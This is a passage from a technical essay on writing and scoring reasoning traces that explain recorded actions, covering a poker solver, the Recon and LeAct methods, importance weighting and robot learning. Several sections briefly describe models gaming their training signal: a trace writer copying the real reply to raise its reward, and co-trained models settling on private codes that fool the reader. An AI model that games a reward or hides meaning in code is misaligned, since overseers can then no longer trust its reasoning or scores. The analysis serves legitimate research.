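The psychologists' experiments work this way. Nisbett and Wilson could say that the word pairs had an effect because they chose who learned which pairs. Morris and colleagues set the features of each home, so their weights measure how far a person's choices moved when a feature changed. But comparing groups shows only what a factor does on average, because nobody saw the same student name a detergent both with and without having learned the pair "ocean" and "moon".

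The test can also mislead. Suppose hearing her friend prompted the customer to order orange juice, but she likes it so much that she would have ordered it anyway. Without the friend, she would still order juice, so the test wrongly implies that hearing the friend was not the cause. An experimenter also can't make her dislike orange juice for a morning to see what she does, and can only rule out other explanations until liking is the main one left.

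Nobody can run such a test on most of the actions people want traces for, because they are in the past, and asking Blair a similar question later would be a new occasion. But researchers can rerun a computer program on exactly the same input with one thing changed, and they do this to test the explanations that AI systems give of themselves.

### What a true trace could be for a game solver

Anyone can rerun a poker solver in this way, but it has no verbal reasons for a trace to match. Solvers commonly play both sides of a game against each other repeatedly, adjusting the probability of each move until neither side could gain much by changing. This produces a table of probabilities without any step that is a thought about a hand.

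Kuhn poker is small enough to check by hand. Two players each put in one chip and receive a jack, a queen or a king. The first player may bet one more chip, and the second must then call (match the bet) or fold (give up the hand). In the solution, the first player bets with a king three times as often as with a jack, and the second player calls with a queen one time in three. When the second player holds a queen, a bet is therefore a bluff only one time in four. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, an average loss of one chip, the same as folding. A language model asked to explain a call might well write "I think my opponent is bluffing", but any trace that argues calling is the better move is false.

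The figure of one in three depends on what the opponent could gain. Suppose the first player holds the jack. If she doesn't bet, she loses her one chip. If she bets, a king always calls and a queen calls with probability $q$, so her average result is

$$\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12\big[-2q + (1-q)\big] = -1 + \tfrac12(1-3q).$$

If $q$ is below one third, this is better than −1 and she should bluff with every jack. If $q$ is above one third, bluffing loses her more than giving up, so she should stop, and then calling with a queen would only lose to kings. At exactly one third, she gains nothing by changing how often she bluffs. An intervention supports this explanation. When the bet is halved and the game is solved again, the queen calls three times in five, which matches the calculation.

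There are at least three candidates for a true trace of the solver's move. A complete record of its calculations would be faithful, but hardly anyone could learn to play from it. A proof that calling one time in three is right would be true of the game, no matter who was playing or why. A statement of what the move depends on, such as "call often enough that bluffing doesn't pay", is true of the solver if changing the bet and solving again changes the move accordingly. That sentence was never part of the solver's calculations, but the gains and losses it describes pushed the probability of calling to one third.

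In larger games, the right probability depends on thousands of possible hands, too many for a readable trace to list. A trace can include the two or three considerations that matter most, and someone with the solver can check whether they do by changing each one and solving again.

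## How the reconstruction score works

Researchers can rerun a poker solver but not a person such as a prime minister, so Zhu and colleagues use a language model as a stand-in. They give it the situation the person faced and one candidate trace, but not what the person said, and have it write the reply. The closer its reply is to the real one, the higher the trace scores. Their method, Recon, has two versions: Recon-Select uses the score to choose among traces, and Recon-GRPO uses it to train the model that writes them.

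### Recon-Select

The program repeats four steps for each past turn in a person's record.

1. The reasoning model writes $N = 4$ traces from the context and the real action, with the same prompt as ordinary backward synthesis. To make the four differ more, the researchers raise the temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, from 0.7 to 1.0 where the model allows it.
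2. The action model reads the context and one of the traces, without the real action, and writes a reply consistent with that trace. It does this separately for each trace.
3. A judge model reads the context, the real reply and all four reconstructed replies, and scores each reconstruction from 0 to 1 on style, intent and values.
4. The program keeps the trace whose reply scored best and discards the other three.

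In symbols, the reply reconstructed from trace $j$ and its average score are

$$\hat a_j = M_a(c, \hat r_j), \qquad S_j = \tfrac13\left(s_j^{\text{style}} + s_j^{\text{intent}} + s_j^{\text{values}}\right),$$

and the program keeps the trace with the largest $S_j$.

This takes $N$ calls to write the traces, $N$ to reconstruct the replies and one to judge them, or $2N + 1$ in total. With four candidates, that is nine calls per turn, compared with one for backward synthesis. Covering all 4,096 of Tony Blair's training turns would take about 37,000 calls, but only once, because the traces can be reused for later predictions. On the court data, predictions improved when the number of candidates went from two to four, but did not improve further with eight.

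The action model writes only one reply per trace and samples its words at random, so a good trace can score lower than a worse one by chance. Averaging the scores of three replies per trace would reduce this effect, but it would take 17 calls per turn.

### What the judge compares

The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The researchers give it these definitions.

| Dimension | What the judge compares |
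|---|---|
| Style | Sentence length, formality, vocabulary, hedges and fillers, and tone, regardless of meaning |
| Intent | The information in the reply, its stance on the immediate topic, whether it asserts, concedes, challenges or deflects, and how it deals with what the previous speaker raised |
| Values | The beliefs the speaker takes for granted, and the moral, social or political principles that should stay the same from one conversation to the next |

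A score of 1 means a very close match, 0.7 to 0.9 a strong match with small gaps, 0.4 to 0.6 a partial match, and 0.1 to 0.3 a weak one. Zero means the reconstruction misses or contradicts the real reply on that dimension. The judge must also deduct points for anything the real reply doesn't support. Without that rule, a long reconstruction that made the real point along with five others would score as well as one that made only the real point.

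The judge sees all four reconstructions together, but is told to compare each one with the real reply independently. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, a system for simulating users, explain the problem with scoring candidates one at a time. A judge might give full marks to both "direct, without explanation" and "directly mock politicians with sarcasm" as descriptions of how someone communicates, although the second is more accurate, and such a tie doesn't help in choosing between them.

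The three dimensions don't all measure reasoning. A trace that includes "I'll keep this short and dry" could raise the style score without giving any reason for the reply. Values can be hard to score. Justice Scalia's turns average 17.5 words, and many short questions reveal nothing about a person's principles, but the scoring judge still has to give them a values score.

The choice of judge also matters. Wu and colleagues scored outputs with one company's model during training and another's in the final test, so that their system couldn't succeed just by fitting one judge's preferences. Zhu and colleagues use Gemini both to score the traces and to decide which method predicts better in the final comparisons, on the same three dimensions. They checked those comparisons against human raters, but not the 0-to-1 scores.

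### An example with invented scores

Suppose an opposition MP asks the prime minister why a hospital in her constituency cancelled 200 operations last month. He answers: "Her party voted against the money for that hospital. Perhaps she would like to explain that to her constituents." The reasoning model reads the question and answer and writes four traces. The action model then receives the question with one trace at a time.

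| Trace | Reply the action model writes from it | Style | Intent | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two hundred operations. Behind that number are people lying awake in pain, and I feel the weight of it. I have to carry compassion and resolve together, and the House must hear both." | "My heart goes out to every patient affected. We will not rest until we have put this right." | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
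| "Our record on hospitals is good and I should defend it." | "We have hired 5,000 more nurses, and waiting lists are falling." | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| "She wants to embarrass me, so I'll hit back." | "We will take no lectures from the party that ran the health service into the ground." | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| "Her party opposed the hospital money, so I'll make her answer for that instead." | "She voted against funding our hospitals. Will she apologise to her constituents?" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

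The trace about compassion and resolve suits almost any answer to bad news, and the action model, which can't see that the prime minister attacked, writes an apology. Someone choosing by eye might well pick this trace anyway, because it is the most fluent and looks most like the "genuine internal monologue" that the prompt requests. The trace about hitting back gets the mood right but not the target. The trace about the hospital money has the plainest content of the four, and it scores highest because it leaves the action model fewer replies to choose from.

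The trace also mentions a vote. If nobody had mentioned that vote earlier in the session, the reasoning model must have taken it from the prime minister's answer, so some of the 0.80 comes from passing on part of the answer. A trace that repeated his answer word for word would score even higher.

### Using the chosen traces on new questions

The researchers want to predict what the prime minister will say next time, when there is no real reply to check against. They calculate the score on his past replies, hoping this will improve predictions of new ones. Recovering the past replies has no use in itself, since they are already on record.

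Given a new context, a search program first looks for similar old ones. It uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and picks the eight past contexts closest to the new one. The search ignores the traces and the replies. The eight cases then go into the prompt, each with its trace and real reply, followed by the new context. If $T$ marks the new case, the prediction is

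$$\hat a_T = M_a\big(\{(c_i, \hat r_i, a_i^*)\}_{i=1}^{8},\; c_T\big).$$

The action model is instructed to study the reasoning in the old traces, think about the new context in the same pattern, and then write a reply that matches the old replies in length and style. It therefore writes its own trace before replying, without hindsight because no reply exists yet. The traces from Recon serve only as examples of how the person supposedly thinks.

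To compare methods, Zhu and colleagues give the action model the same eight cases each time and change only the traces. They keep each hearing, parliamentary sitting, podcast episode or comment thread entirely among the old cases or entirely among the new ones. They assign these sessions at random, not by date, so the examples for an answer that Blair gave in 1999 can include some from 2005. This makes the task easier than predicting the future, but equally so for every method.

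The score doesn't measure whether a trace will be useful again. "I'll remind her how her party voted on that hospital" and "When someone attacks me on spending, I look up how their own party voted" could produce the same reply and earn the same score, but only the second would help much when the next question is about schools. The first describes a single choice and the second a general habit, a difference that a test on one past action can miss. Recon-Select's traces did help with new cases, though modestly, winning at most 54.7% of the decided comparisons with backward synthesis across the four kinds of data.

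### Training the writer on its score

Recon-Select throws away three traces out of four. Recon-GRPO instead trains the reasoning model so that its first attempt is more likely to score well, and afterwards the model writes only one trace per case.

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, the signal for training is

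$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. In Recon-GRPO, a group consists of four traces for the same context and action, and the reward for a trace is

$$R = S - 2V,$$

where $S$ is the average alignment score and $V$ is 1 if the trace repeats the real reply and 0 if it doesn't. A separate call to the judge decides $V$. Because $S$ can't exceed 1, a trace that repeats the reply earns at most −1, which is worse than the worst trace that doesn't repeat it. The penalty is necessary because copying the reply into the trace is the easiest way for the model to raise $S$.

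Suppose four traces earn 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Their signals are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training encourages the best trace and discourages the worst. Now suppose one of the traces that earned 0.6 had instead copied the reply, giving it an alignment of 0.9 and a reward of −1.1. The copy's signal is −1.72, and the other three signals, from best trace to worst, become 0.71, 0.57 and 0.44. Training now encourages the trace that earned 0.5, which it discouraged before, more than half as strongly as the one that earned 0.7. Training on groups like this teaches the model not to copy, but teaches it very little about which reasons are better.

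Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce the same signals as 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, so when four traces are about equally good, small errors by the judge count as much as real differences would. Larger groups give a steadier average to compare with. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more attempts than other methods because it compares each attempt only with others in its group. Four is a small group by comparison, presumably chosen to save computation.

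Zhu and colleagues tried this only on the two prime ministers. They trained on 3,072 of each man's turns and held back another 1,024, so that the search program could also retrieve examples from sessions the model had not trained on. They kept the reasoning model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, which took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Why the action model stays frozen

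Only the reasoning model learns during this training. The action model stays frozen, meaning its internal numbers don't change. If both learned together, they could raise the score by settling on a code instead of finding better reasons.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example with two programs trained together. One picks out the words in a text that justify putting it in a certain class, such as positive or negative reviews, and the other predicts the class from those words alone. The two could learn to use a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. The predictions would then be perfect, but the punctuation mark wouldn't explain why the text belongs in its class.

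Later research found subtler codes in natural language autoencoders, pairs of models in which a writer puts an internal state into words and a reader rebuilds the state from them. Anthropic (2026), which introduced these autoencoders, trains both models together. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested a toy version on artificial data whose true content the researchers knew. In all five runs of the standard training, the pair developed private codes, and the reader relied on false wording. When the researchers used a separate reader that had not been trained with the writer, the rate at which reconstruction depended on the coded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while the true claims kept their influence.

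A frozen action model can't develop a private code with the reasoning model. It interprets a trace as it would any other English text, so the reasoning model has to write something that already has the right effect. The reasoning model could still find phrases that happen to push this particular action model towards the right reply without giving a good reason for it.

The arrangement comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a small model to write advice for a larger one, without changing the larger model. The advice also helped models that weren't used in the training. An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini on tax calculations raised the accuracy of the newer GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, which would be unlikely if the advice were only a private code between the advisor and GPT-4.1 mini. The advisor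 never saw the right answer. On the tax problems, it saw only the problem and the larger model's first attempt, whereas Recon's reasoning model reads the reply before it writes anything.

### A substitute for waiting until the real reply appears

Recon is meant to approximate forward generation with rejection. Ryan and colleagues could use that method for choices between two chatbot answers, but it is impractical for free text such as Blair's replies.

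Rejection sampling keeps a trace only if a model wrote it from the context alone and acting on it led to the real action. Recon loosens the second condition by accepting the closest of four replies instead of waiting for a match. It drops the first condition by letting the model read the real reply before writing the trace, and this is why it needs far fewer attempts. A model that has read the reply is far more likely to write a trace leading to something similar, so four attempts can be enough where a model working from the context alone might need a million.

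In the hospital example, the missing condition would have made a trace about the party's vote unlikely. A model that had read only the MP's question would seldom have thought of how her party voted, so rejection sampling would rarely have produced such a trace, even if the prime minister really was thinking about the vote. Recon easily produces one whether or not he was thinking about it.

The approach also assumes that a person's real reasoning would be the most useful example for predicting that person. Zhu and colleagues have no real reasoning to test this, so they had GPT-5-mini play the person and write down its reasoning before each reply. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then predicted GPT-5-mini's replies to new contexts. Qwen3-8B predicted better when the examples contained GPT-5-mini's original reasoning than when they contained traces Qwen3-8B had written backwards from the replies,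 winning 56.4% of the 307 decided comparisons. That fits the assumption, but GPT-5-mini is the stronger model, and its traces might have made better examples even if they described someone else's thinking. Having GPT-5-mini write the backward traces too would have separated the two explanations.

### What hindsight leaves in the traces

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the traces Recon scores are still rationalisations, because the reasoning model reads the reply before it writes any of them. Recon-Select can only choose among these candidates. If the imaginary prime minister attacked because an aide had just passed him a note reading "funding vote", Recon-Select would pick the most useful of four incomplete accounts, since none of the four traces mentions a note. Training doesn't remove the problem, because the trained model also reads the reply first.

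Hindsight can also change how a trace reaches its conclusion, and checking only the conclusion won't reveal this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed this in mathematics in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with the answer in the prompt and a request to reason towards it. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained one copy of the model on each set. On a standard test, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, within chance variation of the original model's score, while the other copy scored 78.9%.

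Of the solutions written towards the answer, 47.4% stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the others. The model trained on them also stated answers early on new problems, where it had no basis for them. It gave no answer at all on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy. So even in mathematics, where a solution written backwards from the answer can be valid, it can be a bad example of how to find a solution.

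Most of the loss came from the instruction to reason towards the answer. When the prompt still contained the answer but the instructions were neutral, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to about one. The Berkeley prompt is closer to the harmful kind because it asks for the thoughts that lead to a known reply, although it also forbids mentioning that reply.

The reconstruction test would probably miss this problem too. In the hospital example, the highest-scoring trace goes straight to the counter-attack. If the real prime minister had first considered apologising and decided against it, leaving that out would not lower the trace's score, because the action model can reconstruct the action from the conclusion alone. A trace that included his hesitation might score lower, since the action model could predict an apology instead.

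Lee and colleagues found no such harm on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, where the model selects an answer instead of working one out. They also trained models on the traces, whereas Recon puts its traces into a prompt. Answering a hostile question in Parliament takes some working out but has no derivation to get right, so it's hard to say how much of the harm would carry over.

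## The reconstruction score as a probability calculation

Recon's score has no term for hindsight. A reason the prime minister could have had before he answered gets the same score as one someone inferred from his answer afterwards, if both lead to the same reply. Yang and colleagues, who want language models to learn from poker solvers and other experts that don't explain their decisions, derive their score from probability theory. The derivation includes a term for hindsight, but they leave it out when they calculate the score. Ganai and colleagues, who work on robots, keep the term.

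### The trace as a hidden variable

Yang and colleagues write $x$ for the context, $y$ for the action and $z$ for the trace, where *Recon* uses $c$, $a^*$ and $\hat r$. They treat the trace as a hidden variable, something nobody recorded that helps to explain what people recorded.

A language model that reasons before it acts has two relevant probabilities. One is $p(z \mid x)$, the probability that it writes trace $z$ after reading only the context. The other is $p(y \mid x, z)$, the probability that it takes action $y$ after reading the context and the trace. Adding up over every possible trace gives the overall probability of the action:

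$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Training is supposed to raise this number for the solver's actions. Nobody can calculate the sum, because it covers every text the model could write, and forward generation gives a poor estimate when the action is unlikely. Yang and colleagues therefore take their traces from a writer that already knows the action and produces trace $z$ with probability $q(z \mid x, y)$. In LeAct, the writer and the model in training (the student) are the same model with different prompts.

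### Forward delta

LeAct scores a trace by how much it raises the student's probability of the expert's action. The forward delta is

$$\Delta(z; x, y) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

It is "forward" because the student goes from the trace to an action without being shown the expert's action. With natural logarithms, a delta of 0 means the trace makes no difference, and a delta of 0.69 means it doubles the probability of the expert's action. A negative delta means the action is less probable with the trace than with the student's own reasoning.

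All traces for the same action share the same baseline, $\log p(y \mid x)$, so subtracting it doesn't change their order, but it does let a program reject all of them. Recon-Select keeps the best of its four traces even if all four are bad. LeAct writes eight traces per situation and keeps at most two, and only those with a positive delta.

When the expert mixes its moves, Yang and colleagues average the delta over the mix. In Kuhn poker, the solver holding a queen calls a bet one time in three. Suppose the student would call 60% of the time on its own, and 40% of the time after reading a certain trace. The trace's average delta is

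$$\tfrac13 \log\frac{0.40}{0.60} + \tfrac23 \log\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.14,$$

which is positive because the student has moved towards the solver's mix. A trace that insists the opponent is bluffing, and pushes the student to call 95% of the time, gets −1.23, even though calling is one of the solver's own moves.

The student writes these probabilities as a line of text, which a program then reads. In one benchmark, a simulated robot arm stacks cubes and the expert supplies a single action without probabilities, so Yang and colleagues use a similarity score instead. The student's action scores 1 if it has the same type as the expert's, moves the same cube and puts it within a centimetre of the same place, and 0.1 if only the type matches. The delta is the score with the trace minus the score without it. This is close to Recon's score, but with a fixed rule instead of the judge.

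### Correcting for a writer that knows the action

Taking traces from a writer that knows the action distorts the sample. A pollster has a similar problem after interviewing twice as many pensioners as their share of the population warrants, and the usual remedy is to count each pensioner's answer as half. The equivalent for traces is the importance weight:

$$w(z) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{q(z \mid x, y)}.$$

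The numerator of $w$ is the probability that the student, given only the context, would write this trace and then take this action. The denominator is the probability that the writer, who knows the action, would produce the trace. If we average $w$ over the writer's traces, $q$ cancels and the result is exactly $p(y \mid x)$.

Multiplying and dividing by $p(y \mid x)$ splits the weight into three factors:

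$$w(z) = \underbrace{\frac{p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}}_{\exp \Delta} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x, y)}}_{\rho} \cdot\; p(y \mid x).$$

The last factor is the same for every trace, so dividing each weight by the sum of the weights cancels it. The resulting shares determine how strongly the student trains on each trace.

The middle factor, $\rho$, is the probability of a trace given only the context, divided by its probability given both the context and the action. It is small for a trace that only someone who knew the outcome would write. In the hospital question, the best-scoring trace was about how the MP's party had voted. If a model writes such a trace one time in five after reading the prime minister's answer, but one time in 500 after reading only the question, then $\rho$ is 0.01. The trace would have to make the real reply a hundred times more probable than a trace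 with $\rho = 1$ does to get the same weight. The formula therefore compares reasoning, where the trace comes before the action, with rationalisation, where the trace is written once the action is known.

But $p(z \mid x)$ describes what the student would think, and the person may have thought something else. If an aide had passed the prime minister a note about the vote, the trace would be true, but $\rho$ would still be small.

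*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), whose approach LeAct adapts, applies the full weight to ordinary web text, where the hidden variable is the thinking that might lie behind a passage. It describes the weight as favouring thoughts that are simple (probable in advance) and predict the passage, and as penalising thoughts that are "too obvious" (easy to produce once the passage is known). Its program draws four thoughts per passage and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

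### The orange juice order in numbers

Suppose the model can write only four traces about the customer in the cafe, with the invented probabilities below. Multiplying each trace's probability by the chance of juice after it and adding the results gives the overall probability that she orders juice, $0.030 + 0.040 + 0.010 + 0.020$, or about 0.10. Suppose also that the writer that knows she ordered juice is equally likely to produce any of the four, so $q = 0.25$ for each.

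| Trace | $p(z \mid x)$ | $p(\text{juice} \mid x, z)$ | $\Delta$ | $\rho$ | Share by $\exp\Delta$ alone | Share by full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm thirsty" | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.51 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "I like orange juice" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| "I will order orange juice" | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| "Nothing in particular" | 0.44 | 0.045 | −0.80 | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

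"I will order orange juice" ranks first by delta. It has the highest possible delta because it makes the order certain, but it gives no reason for the order. It ranks last by full weight because hardly anyone would think it before choosing, and "I like orange juice" ranks first.

The full weight also gives "I'm thirsty" a share of 0.30, even though that trace lowers the probability of juice. Thirst is so common that many juice orders come from people who were just thirsty. In this example, the full weight gives the probability that each trace lay behind the order, assuming the model's probabilities are right about customers. Delta measures how much a trace helps predict the order, and thirst doesn't help. Someone who wants to predict the next order could reasonably prefer delta, despite its bias toward announcements.

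The example assumes that the writer produces each trace equally often. Suppose instead that the writer produces "I will order orange juice" 70% of the time and each of the other traces 10% of the time. With the full weight, the announcement's share of the training data is still 0.10 in the long run. It turns up seven times as often as before relative to the other traces, but its $\rho$ falls by the same factor relative to theirs. With delta alone, its share rises to 0.89, because nothing offsets the extra copies. Dropping $\rho$ therefore lets the writer's habits affect the training data. With the full weight, the announcement's share is small because people seldom think it beforehand, regardless of how easily the writer produces it.

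The baseline can also be wrong, because LeAct estimates it from four traces that the student writes without knowing the expert's action. In the cafe example, there is a 78% chance that all four would be "I'm thirsty" or "nothing in particular", which would put the estimated probability of juice at about 0.05, half its true value. "I'm thirsty" would then usually count as an improvement. This error affects only which traces LeAct admits, not their order.

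### When $\rho$ can be left out

Yang and colleagues leave out $\rho$ because they find it hard to compute and think delta already measures what matters for the task. They argue that, since all candidates explain the same action, $\rho$ can differ between them only through how well each one explains it, and that it should be roughly constant when the expert takes the action with high probability. Dropping $\rho$ would spoil the ranking only if it were correlated with delta, and they say they didn't see this in their experiments. They concede that estimating $\rho$ would be safer for low-probability actions.

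None of these conditions holds in the cafe. All four traces explain the same order, yet $\rho$ ranges from 0.04 to 2.00, because a trace's probability before the order has little to do with how well it explains the order. The order has a probability of only 0.10. The traces with the highest deltas have the lowest $\rho$.

That last pattern isn't an accident of the invented numbers. Suppose the writer were perfect, and produced each trace exactly as often as it would lie behind this action. By Bayes' rule, $q(z \mid x, y)$ would then equal $p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z) / p(y \mid x)$, and so

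$$\rho = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x, z)} = \exp(-\Delta).$$

With a perfect writer, the two factors would cancel and every trace should get the same weight, because the writer would already have produced the traces in the right proportions. (Yang and colleagues write that both factors equal 1 in this case, but only their product has to equal 1.) Weighting by $\exp\Delta$ alone would count the action twice. In the cafe, a perfect writer produces "I like orange juice" 40% of the time and the announcement 10% of the time, and this weighting raises those shares to 72% and 22%.

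The same equation shows when the argument works. If juice had a probability of 0.9 to begin with, no trace could raise it by more than a ninth, so $\exp\Delta$ could not exceed 1.11 and a perfect writer's $\rho$ could not fall below 0.9. Leaving out $\rho$ would then do little harm, but choosing between the good traces would also help little. The argument depends on the student's probability of the action, not the expert's. A student early in training may give a low probability to a move that the solver nearly always makes.

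Poker is a fairly safe case, because a player has only two or three legal moves and a trained student already gives most of the right moves a reasonable probability. A reply by Tony Blair is at the other extreme, because any exact wording is extremely improbable in advance, so $\rho$ could differ enormously between traces. Recon also leaves out $\rho$, and relies on its prompt and its penalty for copied replies.

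Yang and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle whether adding $\rho$ would improve delta. They found that ranking traces by delta works better than ranking them at random, which shows only that delta is useful. They also compared the probabilities that the student writes out with the ones that its internal numbers imply, and reported agreement on the best trace in 89% to 98% of situations. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because it only requires the best trace by one measure to have a positive delta by the other. Both measures also estimate delta, so comparing them can't reveal an error from leaving out $\rho$.

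LeAct's training also pushes the writer towards the situation that Yang and colleagues warn about. After each round, LeAct trains the knowing writer on the traces with the best deltas, so the writer produces more of them. LeAct also trains the student to write the same traces from the context alone, which raises $p(z \mid x)$ and may offset the effect. Nobody has measured which change is larger.

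The split into delta and $\rho$ uses the same algebra whether $y$ is a poker move or a paragraph, although Yang and colleagues say the split isn't available for web text, where there is no outside expert. Poker moves have a practical advantage, since two or three probabilities are much easier to compare than two paragraphs.

There is another reason to care about $p(z \mid x)$, unrelated to hindsight. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked which worked solutions best help a model learn mathematics problems it can't yet solve. They concluded that a good solution should be probable under the current model and should raise the probability of the right answer. The numerator of the importance weight multiplies these same two quantities. They argue that a training step on a text the model would almost never write does very little to improve what it writes by itself. On this view, "I will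 order orange juice" is a poor training example even if it is true, because the model would have no basis for writing it when the next customer arrives.

### Estimating $\rho$ for a long trace

Computing $\rho$ is possible in principle. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, so a program can run a finished trace through the model once with the action in the prompt and once without it, and compare the results. But the comparison multiplies one ratio for every token, so small differences compound. If two 300-token traces have average ratios of 0.99 and 0.97 per token, their whole-trace values are about 0.05 and 0.0001. The weights then differ by a factor of more than 450, and a slightly unusual choice of words may be the only cause.

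Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, split the weight in the same way for mathematics and programming problems, where traces can run to thousands of tokens. They report that the full ratio varies too much to use, and replace it with its average per token:

$$\rho^{1/\text{length}}.$$

In the example, this turns 0.05 and 0.0001 into 0.99 and 0.97. That removes the noise but introduces what Zhou and colleagues call some bias. The bias looks considerable, because $\rho$ now hardly distinguishes between traces, and the choice depends almost entirely on how often each trace leads to a right answer.

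They also change the writer, warning that a model given the answer may take shortcuts, such as putting the answer straight into the trace. To discourage this, they first have the model solve each problem without the answer. They then train the writer, with the answer in its prompt, to produce the same traces, giving more weight to those that led to correct answers. The writer learns to use the answer to find reasoning that the model might have produced without it, which brings it nearer to the perfect writer.

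Showing the writer the answer still helped. Removing it from the prompt lowered the average accuracy of the small model trained on the writer's traces from 55.7% to 48.2% across five mathematics tests. Before this training, the small model had scored 21.4%.

### Information benefit

Ganai and colleagues apply the full weight to recorded robot movements. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, breaks a trace into types of reasoning, such as the overall plan, a list of visible objects, the current sub-task, the next movement in words, and the position of the gripper. Language and vision models, or human annotators, supply the text for each type. A program then builds several traces for each recorded movement, leaving out each type at random with a fixed probability $d$.

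One model learns from these traces in two formats, and a coin toss decides which it sees. In the first format, it reads the context and learns to write the trace and then the action. Ganai and colleagues call the model in this format the prior model, and it supplies $p$. In the second, it reads the context and the action and learns to write the trace. This is the posterior model, and it supplies $q$. The posterior model then writes a set of candidate traces for each recorded movement (16 in the driving experiments). The program calculates the full weight of each candidate and picks one at random, with chances proportional to the weights. A fresh model trains on the chosen traces.

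The purpose is to find out which types of reasoning help a robot act. Ganai and colleagues define the information benefit of a type of reasoning $R$ as

$$\Delta I_R = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{expert}} \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \text{traces without } R)\big) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{expert}} \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \text{traces with } R)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far a prediction is from the expert's behaviour, and is zero when they match. The benefit is positive if including $R$ brings the prediction closer to that behaviour. If the expert always does the same thing, the benefit is the difference between two log probabilities, so it works like a forward delta, but for a whole type of reasoning instead of a single trace.

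Ganai and colleagues prove that the weights measure this benefit. If we divide the average weight of traces that include $R$ by the average weight of traces that don't, and average the logarithm of the result over the expert's actions, we get $\Delta I_R$. The proof works because $\rho$ cancels. The program left out types of reasoning without looking at the action, so traces with $R$ should make up the same share, $1 - d$, of the traces from the prior and posterior models. They checked this on simulated robot-arm tasks with $d = 0.2$ and found that each type appeared in close to 80% of the traces from both models.

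With many candidates, the odds that a chosen trace includes $R$ are the original odds multiplied by $\exp(\Delta I_R)$. Suppose naming the sub-task raises the probability of the right movement from 0.4 to 0.6, and listing every visible object lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3. With $d = 0.2$, both types start with odds of 4 to 1. The odds for the sub-task rise to 6 to 1, so it appears in 86% of the chosen traces. The odds for the object list fall to 2 to 1, so it appears in 67%. The robot's next model is therefore trained on fewer object lists, even though nobody specified that they were a distraction.

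The cancellation holds for types of reasoning but not for their wording. A plan that mentions an obstacle the robot later swerved around may be easy to write only after seeing the swerve. Ganai and colleagues use the full weight for each trace, so $\rho$ can still count against such a plan. But this check is imperfect, because the prior model learned from texts whose writers could also see the action. In the navigation experiments, the prompt for these texts included the whole path the robot was going to take. The probabilities the prior model assigns to reasoning before the action are therefore based partly on hindsight.

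### Explaining a demonstration with a planner

In all these methods, a learned model estimates the probability of the action given the trace. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a planning program instead. The robot sees one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size, with no description in words. It has to infer the person's goal so that it can do the same task in another kitchen with other objects.

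The explanation it looks for is a short program, $E$, which reads a description of the scene and returns goals, their order, and any conditions to keep. A model that handles both images and text proposes candidate programs. The score follows Bayes' rule:

$$p(E \mid D) \propto p(E) \prod_k p(\tau_k \mid x_k, E),$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $x_k$ is the scene in demonstration $k$, and $\tau_k$ is the movement the person made in it. The factor $p(E)$ is how plausible the program is in advance, like $p(z \mid x)$ for a trace. The other factor is how likely the person would have been to move that way if $E$ was the aim.

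To estimate it, the planner works out how else someone with that aim could have acted. It assumes that people choose a plan more often if there are many easy ways to carry it out. Zandonati and colleagues point out that a detour is evidence of an extra aim only if a more direct route was available. If someone carries a mug around the edge of the table when the middle is clear, they probably have a reason to avoid the middle. If books block the middle, the detour isn't evidence of such a reason. Recon doesn't compare what a person said with what else someone with that motive might have said.

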